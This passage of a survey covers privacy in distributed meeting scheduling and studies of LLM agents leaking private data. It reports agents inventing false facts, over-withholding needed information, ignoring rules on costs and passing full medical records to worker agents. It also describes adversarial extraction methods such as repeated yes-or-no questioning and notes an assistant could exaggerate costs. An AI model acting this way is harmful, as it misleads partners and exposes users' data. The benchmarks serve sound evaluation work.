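where the sum covers all linked pairs.

When agents schedule meetings, each variable is the time at which one agent plans to attend one meeting. The cost is infinite if Ana's and Ben's agents pick different times for the same meeting, or if one agent books two meetings at once. All other costs come from the users' preferences. For example, if the meeting is worth 5 to Ben and keeping Tuesday morning free is worth 2, meeting on Tuesday morning gains him 3. The agents look for the schedule with the highest total gain, which is also the one with the lowest total cost.

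Ben's agent has its own copy of the meeting time, so his preferences can stay in constraints that no other agent sees. But the copies make the problem larger. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which two agents, each with two options, have four combinations to consider without copies and sixteen when each agent also has a copy of the other's variable.

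### Counting the calendars that remain possible

In *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) proposed a general way to score how much privacy agents lose in a negotiation. An agent's private information is one *state* out of a known set of possible states. The other agents have beliefs about which state is true, and the agent assigns those beliefs a value based on how comfortable it is with them. Its privacy loss is the drop in that value between the start and end of the negotiation.

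Suppose Carla's calendar has four slots and she values each free slot at 1, 2 or 3. She has 3⁴ = 81 possible states. If Ben's agent learns her value for one slot, 27 states remain. With all states equally likely at the start, she has lost

log₂ 81 − log₂ 27 = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

Ben's agent can learn such a value from a single cost message because, in the experiments, everyone knows how much each meeting is worth to each participant. If the meeting is worth 5 to Carla and her agent reports a gain of 3 for Tuesday morning, Ben's agent can subtract 3 from 5 to find that she values that slot at 2.

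Messages often combine several agents' gains. Suppose Ana's agent receives one total of 7 for Ben and Carla, and the meeting is worth 5 to each of them. Their values for the slot must add up to 3, so one value is 1 and the other is 2. Ana's agent can't tell whose is whose, but it can discard every state in which either of them values the slot at 3. That leaves 54 of the 81 states for each. Another message about the same slot may reveal who holds which value. The agents in the experiments collect all these equations and eliminate every possible state that contradicts any of them.

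Maheswaran and colleagues compared six measures of the resulting loss. Three look at the whole calendar, and the other three apply the same ideas to one slot at a time. They scaled each measure from 0 (nothing lost) to 1 (everything known). When the 81 states of Carla's calendar shrink to 27, the six measures give very different answers:

| What the measure counts | Whole calendar | Slot by slot |
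|---|---:|---:|
| States or values eliminated | 67.5% | 25% |
| Entropy lost | 25% | 25% |
| Drop in the chance that a guess is wrong | 2.5% | 25% |

The chance of guessing a whole calendar hardly changes until very few calendars remain. Maheswaran and colleagues point out that an observer must narrow 10,000 possible states to 20 before this measure shows a loss of 5%. They consider it the easiest of the six measures to dismiss.

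### When handing over every calendar leaks less

A common argument for distributed scheduling is that nobody has to give their calendar to a central server. Maheswaran and colleagues tested this argument by comparing distributed scheduling with the simplest alternative, in which one agent collects the other agents' calendars and works out the schedule.

In one experiment, three agents had to arrange two meetings, one for all three and one for two of them. Each agent can lose privacy to two others, so there are six possible losses. If two agents send their complete calendars to the third, two of the six losses occur in full, and the average loss is 2/6 = 1/3. With *N* agents, *N* − 1 of the *N*(*N* − 1) possible losses occur, so the average is 1/*N*.

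In OptAPO, a distributed algorithm, agents begin by telling their neighbours about their constraints. One agent sends its calendar to the other two and receives theirs. This causes four of the six possible privacy losses, or 2/3, before the algorithm starts looking for a schedule.

The second algorithm, SynchBB, puts the agents in a chain. The first agent chooses a time and passes its choice and its gain to the next, which adds its own, and so on to the end. The best total found so far travels back up the chain, and the agents abandon any partial plan that can't beat it. An agent in the middle therefore sees totals from both directions and can subtract what it knows about one side to learn about the other. Maheswaran and colleagues ran SynchBB with three to seven slots and three to seven possible values per slot, ten times for each combination and each of two chains. It lost clearly more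 privacy than centralization on five of the six measures. The two were close only on the sixth, the chance of guessing a whole calendar.

As the number of possible values per slot rose from three to seven, the loss went up on some measures and down on others.

The 1/*N* baseline is an average, so it can make centralization look safer than it is. With a hundred agents, the baseline would be only 1%, even though one agent would have all hundred calendars. The baseline also leaves out anything the agents can infer about one another from the finished schedule.

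### Better algorithms, and what they still leak

Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues (2005) tested newer algorithms in *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms*, a reply dated only days after the VPS paper appeared. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original experiment. The tests used seven scheduling scenarios, four with three agents and three with four, so the centralized baseline was 0.33 with three agents and 0.25 with four. The main measure was entropy lost slot by slot.

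They compared three algorithms with SynchBB:

- **SynchID** also arranges the agents in a chain, and they take turns, but cost messages travel only upwards.
- **ADOPT** sends similar cost messages, but the agents don't wait for one another. A message may include the gains of one agent further down or of several, and the recipient often can't tell how many.
- **DPOP** has each agent send a single cost message. It contains a whole table, with the best total that the agents below can achieve for every choice the agents above might make.

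All three lost less privacy than centralization on average, while SynchBB often lost more. ADOPT lost significantly less than centralization in all seven scenarios, and DPOP did so in six. Greenstadt and colleagues report that both lost less than half as much as centralization, which is a slight overstatement because ADOPT lost more than half as much in the first scenario with three values per slot (0.18 against 0.33).

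Greenstadt and colleagues had expected DPOP to do badly because its tables contain so much information, and ADOPT to do badly because it sends so many messages. But an ADOPT message is hard to interpret if the recipient doesn't know whose gains it includes. When the researchers gave recipients this information, ADOPT's loss in the same scenario rose from 0.18 to 0.28, which was worse than SynchID's 0.22.

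A programmer can accidentally remove this protection. One way to run ADOPT is to convert gains into costs by subtracting each gain from a large number, such as 1,000. An agent that receives a cost of 2,993 can then round it to 3,000 and infer that the message contains three gains totaling 7.

The losses were also very uneven. In a chain, the top agent never lost any privacy, and the bottom agent lost the most, with both ADOPT and DPOP. Costs travel upwards, so the top agent receives information about everyone and sends no costs. Organising the agents as a tree made DPOP faster, but it leaked more because each branch combines the gains of fewer agents. Greenstadt and colleagues warn that people who value privacy may stop cooperating if they notice that their agents always end up at the bottom. Still, when they looked only at the agent that had learned the most, centralization always scored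 the maximum loss of 1, and every distributed algorithm scored less.

These results depend on how well the agents draw inferences. The method of crossing out states used only the contents of cost messages and may have missed some of what an agent could infer, so Greenstadt and colleagues describe its results as lower bounds. For DPOP, they also used brute force, running the protocol on every possible combination of calendars and keeping those that produced exactly the messages an agent had received. With three agents, three slots and three values per slot, there are 27³ = 19,683 combinations. The size of the remaining set is the denominator of the privacy approximation ratio from a participant's perspective.

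The simulations took several days instead of several hours, and most of DPOP's advantage disappeared. Its privacy loss was now similar to that of the centralized approach, or worse. Greenstadt and colleagues could not run the same test on ADOPT, because its messages depend on random starting values and on which message arrives first. ADOPT's good scores therefore remain untested against a determined observer. The experiments suggest that DPOP spreads the leakage among more agents than a central server would, but doesn't clearly reduce the total.

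### What the others already believed

VPS also depends on what the other agents believe before the negotiation starts. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) objects that agents usually know nothing about one another's preferences, so they have to assume that all possibilities are equally likely.

This assumption can hide a leak completely. Suppose Ana's agent learns that Ben's and Carla's values for a slot add up to 4. Ben's could still be 1, 2 or 3, so no state disappears and VPS as used in the experiments records no loss. But suppose Ana knows from experience that Carla almost never minds meeting at that hour, so she was already 90% sure that Carla's value is 1 and thought 2 and 3 equally likely. She is now 90% sure that Ben's value is 3. The entropy of his value has fallen from 1.585 bits to 0.57, a loss of about one bit.

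The framework can handle this case because it allows any beliefs and any value function, but the six measures can't, because they count only the states that an observer has ruled out for certain. Replacing the counts with probabilities would help, but somebody has to choose the probabilities, and different choices give different losses. With counting, everyone who uses the same inference method at least gets the same answer.

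Savaux and colleagues instead put a price on each disclosure. In their example, three students who live in Paris, Berlin and Brussels want to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Travel to London would cost them $230 in total, compared with $690 for Rome and $910 for Madrid. Each student also names a price for revealing what a particular trip would cost, since the others could use that cost to work out where the student lives. The student in Berlin would pay $100 to avoid revealing the cost for London but only $10 for Rome.

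The student bears that cost as soon as the agent proposes London, even if the group meets elsewhere. An algorithm that tries all three cities may find the cheapest trip and still leave the students worse off than one that stops early. Savaux and colleagues therefore changed two existing search algorithms so that an agent makes a proposal only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the disclosure. They report much less privacy loss with little effect on the quality of the schedules.

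Prices remove the need to guess what others believe, but users have to set the prices. Few could say whether hiding a free Tuesday is worth $10 or $100 to them.

### Hiding more than the calendar

Designers can encrypt the messages instead of measuring the leakage. They first have to decide what to hide, because calendars aren't the only private information in a schedule. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) distinguishes four kinds of privacy.

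| Kind | What an agent should not learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent privacy | Who else takes part, apart from those it deals with directly | A chief executive is arranging to see a journalist and another company's chief executive. The journalist could guess that a merger is coming. |
| Topology privacy | Which other agents and decisions depend on one another | An airline's interest in an airport's landing slots gives away a planned route. |
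| Constraint privacy | The contents of constraints that don't involve it | The hours when someone is busy |
| Decision privacy | What the others' variables are in the final solution | The time of a meeting it won't attend |

Nearly all the earlier work, including the VPS experiments, concerned only constraint privacy. Greenstadt and colleagues found that trees leak more than chains, but they assumed every agent knew the whole structure. Léauté and Faltings reply that trees are better if the structure is secret. In a suitable tree, agents exchange messages only with agents they already share a constraint with, so nobody has to learn who else is involved.

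No algorithm can hide what the solution itself reveals, which Léauté and Faltings call *semi-private information*. If neighbours on a map must have different colours and only two colours are available, every agent can work out its neighbours' colours from its own. This output leakage limits all four kinds of privacy.

Their simplest method, P-DPOP, disguises the tables that agents send in DPOP. Suppose Carla's agent has to pass a table through Ben's agent to Ana's, which is higher up the tree. The rows are Ben's possible times, the columns are Ana's, and each entry is the number of conflicts. Ana's agent has secretly sent Carla's a codename for itself, a shuffled list of codenames for its times, and a large random number for each column. Carla's agent adds each column's number to the entries in that column. A column with 0 and 1 conflicts might become 620,961 and 620,962. Ben's agent can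 still see which of his times has fewer conflicts in that column, as it needs to, but not how many conflicts each time has. Ana's agent subtracts the random numbers when the table arrives.

In the experiments, the disguise made P-DPOP only slightly slower than ordinary DPOP at scheduling meetings, and P-DPOP coloured maps with 22 agents in a median time of less than 30 seconds. But Ben's agent can still calculate the differences between entries in the same column. A stronger version, P²-DPOP, encrypts the entries so that nobody can compare them without help from all the agents, which gives full constraint and decision privacy. But on the computers of the time, with three people and eight time slots, it could schedule at most four two-person meetings within a ten-minute limit.

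All these versions assume that agents don't collude. In P-DPOP, Ana's agent could give Ben's agent the random numbers, which would let Ben read Carla's table.

### Protection against coalitions

In *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm*, Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai (2019) presented PC-SyncBB, a secure version of SynchBB. They describe PC-SyncBB as the first privacy-preserving DCOP algorithm that withstands coalitions. It protects constraints, topology and decisions, but not the agents' identities, and all the agents know the order in which they take turns. The agents must be semi-honest, and fewer than half of them may collude, so in a group of three, no two may collude.

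As in SynchBB, the agents take turns extending a plan and abandon it once it costs at least as much as the best complete plan so far. But no agent sees a plan's cost. For every pair of agents with a common constraint, the cost exists only as two random-looking shares that add up to it.

Suppose Ana's agent has chosen the second of three times, and Ben's agent now chooses one as well. Given Ben's choice, the constraint between them costs 5, 2 or 7, depending on Ana's. The agents create the shares without telling each other what they chose:

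1. Ana's agent encrypts the list 0, 1, 0, with the 1 marking her choice, and sends it to Ben's agent, which can't read it.
2. The encryption allows Ben's agent to add encrypted numbers and to multiply them by numbers it knows. It uses the list to pick out the cost for Ana's choice, still encrypted, without learning which cost that is.
3. It subtracts a random number, say 61, and returns the result. Ana's agent decrypts it and gets 2 − 61 = −59, which is 41 modulo 100.
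4. Ana's agent keeps 41 and Ben's keeps 61. Together they make 102, which is 2 modulo 100, the correct cost.

The agents also hold the cost of the best plan so far in shares. To compare it with the current plan's cost, each agent subtracts its shares of the current cost from its share of the best cost. The agents then use a general MPC protocol to add up the differences and reveal only whether the current plan is cheaper. This step needs the honest majority. Each agent also tries its options in a secret random order, so the others can't tell which option a comparison refers to.

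Tassa and colleagues timed the comparison on separate machines in an Amazon data centre. The agents can do the preparation before they know their inputs.

| Agents | Preparation (ms) | Comparison (ms) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 12.4 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 20.2 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 47.2 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 135.3 | 3.6 |

Each comparison takes only a few milliseconds, but a search can require thousands of them. In tests with seven agents and six options each, an earlier algorithm that protects agents only if nobody colludes took about a hundred times as long as unprotected SynchBB. PC-SyncBB, which adds further protection, took about a hundred times as long as the earlier algorithm, but only about ten times as long not counting preparation time. Tassa and colleagues consider PC-SyncBB feasible for problems of moderate size.

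PC-SyncBB still leaks a little. Tassa and colleagues acknowledge that it may reveal some information about which agents share constraints, a leak they call very benign. The length of the search can also reveal information. Léauté and Faltings point out that the running time of any algorithm that stops exploring bad plans early depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy. In meeting scheduling, that reflects how busy people are. PC-SyncBB abandons bad plans early too, and its agents see the outcome of every comparison. A simulator given only the final schedule couldn't determine how many comparisons to produce, so the algorithm doesn't meet the strict definition of revealing nothing but the result.

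DPOP avoids this clue because its workload doesn't depend on how busy people are. PC-SyncBB could avoid it by never abandoning a plan, but seven agents with six options each would then have to compare all 279,936 complete plans. At the measured speeds, preparing and making the comparisons would alone take about an hour.

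## AI assistants that negotiate for different people

When AI assistants arrange a meeting in ordinary language, nobody has fixed a function for them to compute. Ana, Ben and Carla each ask their assistant to find a good time, but don't say whether that means the earliest free hour, the one that disturbs the fewest appointments or the one Carla likes best. The assistants settle this as they talk, and they also choose what to mention.

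The simulation definition doesn't work here because it requires the agreed result to be specified. If the result is only the chosen hour, almost every conversation fails, since the others learn more than the hour even from "Ben can't do Tuesday". Defining the result as whatever the assistants chose to say would let every conversation pass, even one in which they read out their calendars. People would accept something between these two definitions, but no formula specifies it, so "nothing but the result" has no exact meaning in free conversation.

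### Judging a disclosure by its setting

Researchers who test language-model agents often use *contextual integrity* instead, an idea from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. The data are the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only a message's content can't distinguish the proper flow from the improper one.

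One of the prompts in *Loose Lips* instructs an agent to check, before it includes a piece of personal information, who is disclosing it and in what role, who will receive it, and what task the sender is performing. Under the prompt, the agent should include the information only if the person concerned could reasonably expect it to be used that way.

Suppose the assistants of two colleagues, Carla and Ben, are scheduling a work meeting. Carla's assistant proposes Tuesday at two, and Ben's replies that he can't come because he has an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. Ben would expect the clinic and perhaps his family to know about the session, but not his colleagues. Scheduling the meeting requires only the fact that he is busy, so the reply violates contextual integrity, while "He's busy then" would not. If his doctor's assistant had proposed the same hour for a blood test, naming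 the clinic might have been appropriate.

"He has a medical appointment" is a harder case, because workplaces and people differ on whether sharing it is appropriate. An agent can use contextual integrity to decide which questions to ask, but the answers depend on norms that somebody has to supply. Sharma and colleagues used labels that GPT-5 had produced while playing three kinds of people, who cared about privacy a lot, moderately or hardly at all, and combined the three sets. The accuracy of their leakage rates therefore depends on the quality of these labels.

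### Five assistants with crowded calendars

The clinic session is an example of the private descriptions that Zou and colleagues attached to calendar entries in *CalBench*. Each game has five assistants, each with a 16-slot calendar, and five meetings that arrive one after another and involve three assistants each. Some entries can't be moved. The cost of moving any other entry is the same in 45 of the 90 tasks and may be low, medium or high in the other 45.

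For each meeting, the assistants first exchange messages. Each participant then submits its own calendar changes, and the meeting counts as scheduled only if all three put it in the same slot and earlier meetings remain consistent. The instructions forbid the assistants to share their costs or to tell outsiders the details of an appointment, but they may say that a slot is difficult. Zou and colleagues tested seven models in mixed teams. Four models played in every game, and the other three took turns as the fifth player.

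The leakage score adapts VPS, which the 2005 scheduling experiments used to count the calendars that remained possible. Counting works badly for free text, so after each round a separate prompt asks every assistant how its beliefs about the others' slots have changed. For each slot, the assistant gives a number from −3 (much more likely to be free) to +3 (much more likely to be busy). A shift of 3 in the right direction counts as one slot, a shift of 1 as a third of a slot, and any shift in the wrong direction as nothing. If Ana's assistant reports +3 for an hour when Ben is busy, −1 for an hour when he is free and +2 for another free hour, Ben has leaked the equivalent of 1⅓ slots. The score adds up what all the observers learned about an agent during the game, so it can exceed 16, and then subtracts five slots to allow for unavoidable communication.

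Leakage ranged from 3.49 slot-equivalents for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.18 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last three columns of the table describe the games with varied costs. Avoidable cost is the cost to an assistant's user beyond that of the best possible schedule, and uneven burden is how far that excess was from the group average.

| Model | Leakage, equal costs | Leakage, varied costs | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Uneven burden |
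|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.18 | 15.27 | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.68 | 12.85 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.49 | 8.56 | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.87 | 8.10 | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.90 | 7.21 | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.38 | 4.60 | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.30 | 3.49 | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.63 |

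With varied costs, the models that leaked more also scheduled more meetings, with small exceptions. The pattern was weaker with equal costs, where Qwen scheduled the most meetings (93.3%) but leaked about half as much as DeepSeek.

Zou and colleagues treat the leakage scores as a lower bound, because an assistant may not notice or report everything it could have inferred. As a check, they showed another model the messages each assistant had received in 90 games and asked it for the same kind of numbers. Its answers contained 4,490 slot-equivalents of correct inference, compared with 1,752 in the assistants' own reports. Subtracting the five-slot allowance, as the published scores do, narrows the gap to 2,552 against 1,491. But only 53% of the shifts the assistants reported pointed towards the truth, so some of the measured leakage may be lucky guessing. The scores are probably better for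 ranking the models than for measuring how much any of them leaked.

No assistant revealed a private description in these games. In an earlier series, which used teams of identical models and, in some games, an agent that pried, Zou and colleagues found 35 such leaks in 36,858 messages. The assistants disclosed other information much more often. They passed on a third agent's availability 6,971 times, and 797 messages gave a cost as a number despite the instructions, 712 of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

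### What an assistant's silence costs its user

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little, but when costs varied, its users incurred far higher costs than necessary. Zou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the messages and found that it proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often. However, it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others.

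Suppose Ben could meet on Tuesday by moving something important, or on Wednesday by moving a trip to the library. If his assistant says only that both days are possible, the others have no reason to prefer Wednesday. If it adds that Tuesday would be difficult, they can choose Wednesday, which disrupts him less, but they also learn that he has something important on Tuesday, though not what it is.

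The results with equal costs support this explanation. When there were no cost differences to mention, GPT-5.4 Mini's avoidable cost and uneven burden were within the normal range. But the evidence comes from one model, and a manual check showed that the automatic search found only about 63% of cost messages.

Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less, but its avoidable cost was low partly because the measure leaves out meetings it failed to schedule. Among games in which a model scheduled all its meetings, Llama had the second-highest avoidable cost, after GPT-5.4 Mini. Its results are therefore weak evidence that an assistant can leak this little and still share the burden fairly.

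Zou and colleagues also ran four rule-based programs on the same 90 tasks. These programs exchange data in a fixed format, so they can't mention a clinic. The figures below are for varied costs.

| Program | What the agents exchange | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMAP | All costs, sent to the organiser of the meeting | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
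| SD-MAP | Possible or impossible, one slot at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| DSM-private | Scores for up to two slots at a time | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

DSM-private had no measured leakage but scheduled fewer than half the meetings (45.8% with equal costs). Its messages still revealed some information, amounting to 864 slot-equivalents over the 90 games before the allowance was applied. That is about 1.9 per agent per game, which an allowance of five would reduce to zero.

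The programs' leakage scores are not comparable with the language models'. A fixed rule converts each of a program's messages into a change of belief, while the models' scores depend on what the assistants said they had learned. The scores of 12.40 and 12.85 therefore do not show that Claude leaked about as much as a program that reveals every cost. The scheduling rates are comparable, and IMAP's was better than every language model's. For an ordinary meeting, people who are willing to show one organiser their costs would do better with a simple program than with a conversation.

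*CalBench* assumes that agents report truthfully. An assistant that called every inconvenient slot very difficult could shift the burden to others, who would have no way to check. The more a group relies on these reports to divide the burden fairly, the more an assistant gains by exaggerating.

### Working under written rules

In *CalBench*, every assistant has the same general instructions. Two other benchmarks give each agent specific rules about what to keep secret, which makes it easier to tell when an agent has broken one.

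*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs agents that work for different organisations and gives them a joint task, such as producing a schedule, table or document. Each agent has private memories and one privacy rule. For example, a logistics company's agent must not reveal the company's meetings with other firms. It can tell a partner that Thursday is taken, but not that the company is meeting Company C that day. The benchmark has 100 scenarios of up to 20 turns each, and four models played both the agent that starts the conversation and the one that answers.

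The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which a pair met every requirement of the task, broke no privacy rule, or did both. Each row averages over the four partners. The last column shows how often a pair would have done both if the two kinds of success were unrelated.

| Starting model | Task, no rules | Task, with rules | No rule broken | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
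| GPT-5.1 | 81.8 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 54.3 | 53 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.0 | 41.3 | 71.0 | 30.3 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 19.8 | 23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.3 | 46.3 | 69.5 | 18.5 | 32 |

Park and colleagues conclude that privacy rules substantially damage collaboration. The average share of requirements met fell for all four starting models, by 3 to 8 points, but the rate of complete task success fell for only two and rose for the other two. The rates in the "both" column are low largely because a run must complete the task and also follow the privacy rules. Only Qwen's rate was much lower than it would be if the two outcomes were independent, so Qwen often broke a rule when it completed the task.

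The starting model affected the outcome about twice as much as its partner did. Telling the second agent to take the lead didn't consistently change this. The partner still mattered for weak models. For example, Llama's joint success rate rose from 6% when paired with another Llama to 43% when paired with GPT-5.1.

Park and colleagues also examined how the agents failed:

- Among 720 conversations with the lowest possible privacy score, 75% had their first violation within the first three turns.
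- In 35 of 100 sampled task failures, an agent had blanked out information that the task needed. One agent had to hide the port number in a server's address and hid most of the address as well.
- In 41 of the 100, an agent had changed a fact. Told to describe locations only in general terms, one agent gave the wrong street.

The invented facts are particularly harmful, because the partner can't tell them from real ones. A refusal at least shows that something is missing.

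In *PAC-BENCH*, the partner usually has the same goal as the agent. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against a partner that tries to extract their secrets. The agent has a task, a privacy policy and a document about its user, and another model questions it. The benchmark has 7,852 cases in ten areas, including medicine, recruitment and housing. It combines five kinds of policy, from a simple list of forbidden items to rules that conflict with the task, with five methods of questioning. Some of these methods come from AgentLeak, a benchmark for multi-agent systems.

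The privacy score is the percentage of protected facts that the agent withheld, and the utility score is the percentage of necessary facts that it shared. An agent that shares nothing gets 100 for privacy and 0 for utility. Leading models withheld more than 99% of the protected facts. GLM-5.1 had the best average of the two scores, 94.6, followed by GPT-5.4 with 92.6. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that privacy and usefulness don't fundamentally conflict.

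Many of the 22 models did well at only one of two things: keeping secrets or sharing what the task needed. Llama 3.3 70B kept 98% of the secrets but shared only 75% of the needed information, while Apertus-70B shared 82% but kept only 58% of the secrets. The weakest models revealed more than half of the secrets. They were often small models that people can run on their own devices, sometimes to avoid sending private data to a company.

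How the attacker asked mattered much more than the kind of policy. A series of yes-or-no questions did the most damage on average, for the same reason that repeated comparisons exposed Ben's secret number. Asking gradually over several turns was also effective. Agents resisted direct requests for everything more easily, so testing with only those requests would make an agent look safer than it is.

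The privacy scores may well be too high, because the scoring method searches the text for the protected facts and misses paraphrases. Llama 3.3 appears to leak far less here than in *PAC-BENCH*, where about a third of the conversations it started broke a rule. *PAC-BENCH* used a language model to judge the messages, which could recognise a partial disclosure, and a single violation counted as a failure.

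Zheng and colleagues also tried PrivacyChecker, which makes an agent check the flow of information before it answers. It raised the privacy scores of three weak models by 6 to 28 points with little effect on utility. The largest gain, for Ministral-3-3B, is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores for that model (48.3 and 62.0).

### When the assistant has to work out the rules

A user can't write a rule for every fact an assistant might remember. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether agents can judge what is proper to share. They used ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, on topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. One agent spoke for one of these people in 49 situations, such as writing to a landlord or consulting a psychiatrist. The other agent played the landlord or psychiatrist and had its own memories. Every possible pairing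 of people across the 49 situations gave 10 × 9 × 49 = 4,410 cases.

Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the first agent, and five played the second. *Completeness* is the share of necessary facts that the first agent disclosed, and *leakage* is the share of improper facts that it disclosed. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the highest completeness, at 45.6%, and its leakage was 4.7%. (Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's averages as 39.8% and 3.6%.) Llama 3.1 8B disclosed 24.5% of the necessary facts and 0.8% of the improper ones. If 100 of the 147 facts were improper in some situation, Qwen would disclose about five of them and Llama about one.

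No model combined high completeness with low leakage. Sharma and colleagues call this link a structural feature of current systems, but their own experiment with prompts casts doubt on that. When they told the agents to follow contextual integrity, leakage fell by about 61% on average, according to the paper, and completeness hardly changed. That average may be too favourable, since leakage fell by 43% and 16% and rose by 4% in the three models with separate figures, though the 43% drop was in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had been one of the leakiest models. Telling agents that the task was of the utmost importance increased leakage by 39%.

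Some agents leaked more in longer conversations. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in one turn and 4.9% over six. The increase was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-8B-Thinking showed no increase, so the threefold rise that the paper emphasises applies to only one of the three models tested. The choice of the second agent made almost no difference, but that agent had not been told to seek private information.

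### Silence, abstraction or better judgement

Across the studies, agents often leak information near the start. Most first violations in *PAC-BENCH* came within three turns, and leakage per turn in *Loose Lips* peaked in the first or second. In *CalBench*, the assistant that spoke first in a meeting lost 4.71 slot-equivalents, compared with 3.78 for those that followed, and had no clearly lower cost. Checking the first few messages would therefore prevent much of the leakage, but it wouldn't stop a patient questioner like those in *POLAR-Bench*.

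Instructions also helped in each study that varied them. Without explicit privacy instructions, scores in *PAC-BENCH* fell by 12 points. But asking the agents to reason step by step about their rules did not consistently help. In *Loose Lips*, models that reason before they answer leaked slightly more than similar models that don't.

The two studies seem to disagree about how a model's ability affects leakage, but they measure ability differently. Zheng and colleagues found that models with better scores on a difficult science test kept more secrets. Sharma and colleagues report that more capable models leak more, but by "more capable" they mean models that disclosed more of the facts their task required. Within the Qwen family, the smallest models leaked the most, which fits the *POLAR-Bench* result quite well.

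Some of the low leakage occurred because models shared little information of any kind. GPT-5.4 Mini did not reveal its costs, and Llama 3.3 and several other models in *POLAR-Bench* withheld facts that the task needed. Llama 3.1 8B, however, was also somewhat more selective in *Loose Lips*. It disclosed about half as many necessary facts as the model that disclosed the most, but only a sixth as many improper ones.

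Agents are surprisingly bad at abstraction, which means giving a vaguer version of a fact. Some rules in *PAC-BENCH* forbid mentioning certain information, while others allow an agent to share it in an altered form, such as without exact numbers. Depending on the starting model, privacy scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 under the first kind of rule and from 0.25 to 0.37 under the second. Of the 41 failures with changed facts, 30 occurred under the second kind. Agents are better at omitting information than at abstracting it correctly, although the abstraction that *CalBench* teams seem to need, such as "Tuesday would be difficult", is very simple.

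The best evidence of judgement comes from GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which shared most of what the task needed and kept nearly all the secrets, but they had a written policy to follow. *Loose Lips* tested judgement without a written policy, but only in open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so its results don't show how well the leading models would do without one.

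## Messages and memory inside one multi-agent AI system

Agents that work for the same organisation also pass private information to one another in messages that the people they serve never see. Suppose Ben asks a clinic's AI system to book a follow-up appointment. A *coordinator* agent takes the request, delegates parts of it to *worker* agents and tells Ben that he can come on Tuesday at two. The clinic checks that reply before it goes out and finds nothing wrong. But when the coordinator asked a worker to verify Ben's insurance, it included his complete medical record. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a case like this from an audit of real healthcare systems.

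The coordinator violated *data minimization*, the principle that each agent should receive only the data its task requires. The worker needed Ben's name and policy number but not his diagnoses. Data minimization is a weaker requirement than the simulation definition, because a worker may see the fields it needs in full. It is also harder to state exactly. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to determine which data a request in ordinary language requires.

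### What a check of the final answer misses

AgentLeak is a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a *vault* of private fields. The median vault has 29 fields, three of which are necessary for the task. Two experts rated every field, and a field counted as necessary only if both thought the task at least probably required it.

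El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario twice on each of five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and one worker. They obtained 4,979 complete traces, each recording both runs. AgentLeak can monitor seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. The large-scale results cover only the final output, messages and shared memory.

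A program first searches each channel for unique marker strings planted in the vault, then for patterns such as credit card numbers. Finally, a language model looks for reworded private facts, such as "is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnosis code. On test passages, this procedure missed about 7% of leaks and flagged about 5% of harmless passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leakage rates lower bounds because the procedure misses some leaks, but false alarms raise the rates. An expert confirmed 94 of 100 sampled leaks, so false alarms can't explain most of the result.

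A trace counts as leaking if at least one private field gets out. Final outputs leaked in 27.2% of traces, compared with 43.2% when a single agent did the whole job. However, messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of traces and shared memory in 46.7%. At least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9%. (The lower rate for final outputs may have little to do with teamwork. El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that the coordinator gets a more structured description of the task, which could make its answers shorter.)

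El Yagoubi and colleagues found that in 41.7% of all traces, a message or the memory leaked while the final output was clean. Overall, 68.9% of traces leaked, and 27.2% leaked in the output. An audit of final outputs would therefore miss about 61% of the traces that leaked (41.7/68.9). They report that such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, which understates their result.

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Leaked only inside | Leaking traces that an output check misses |
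|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
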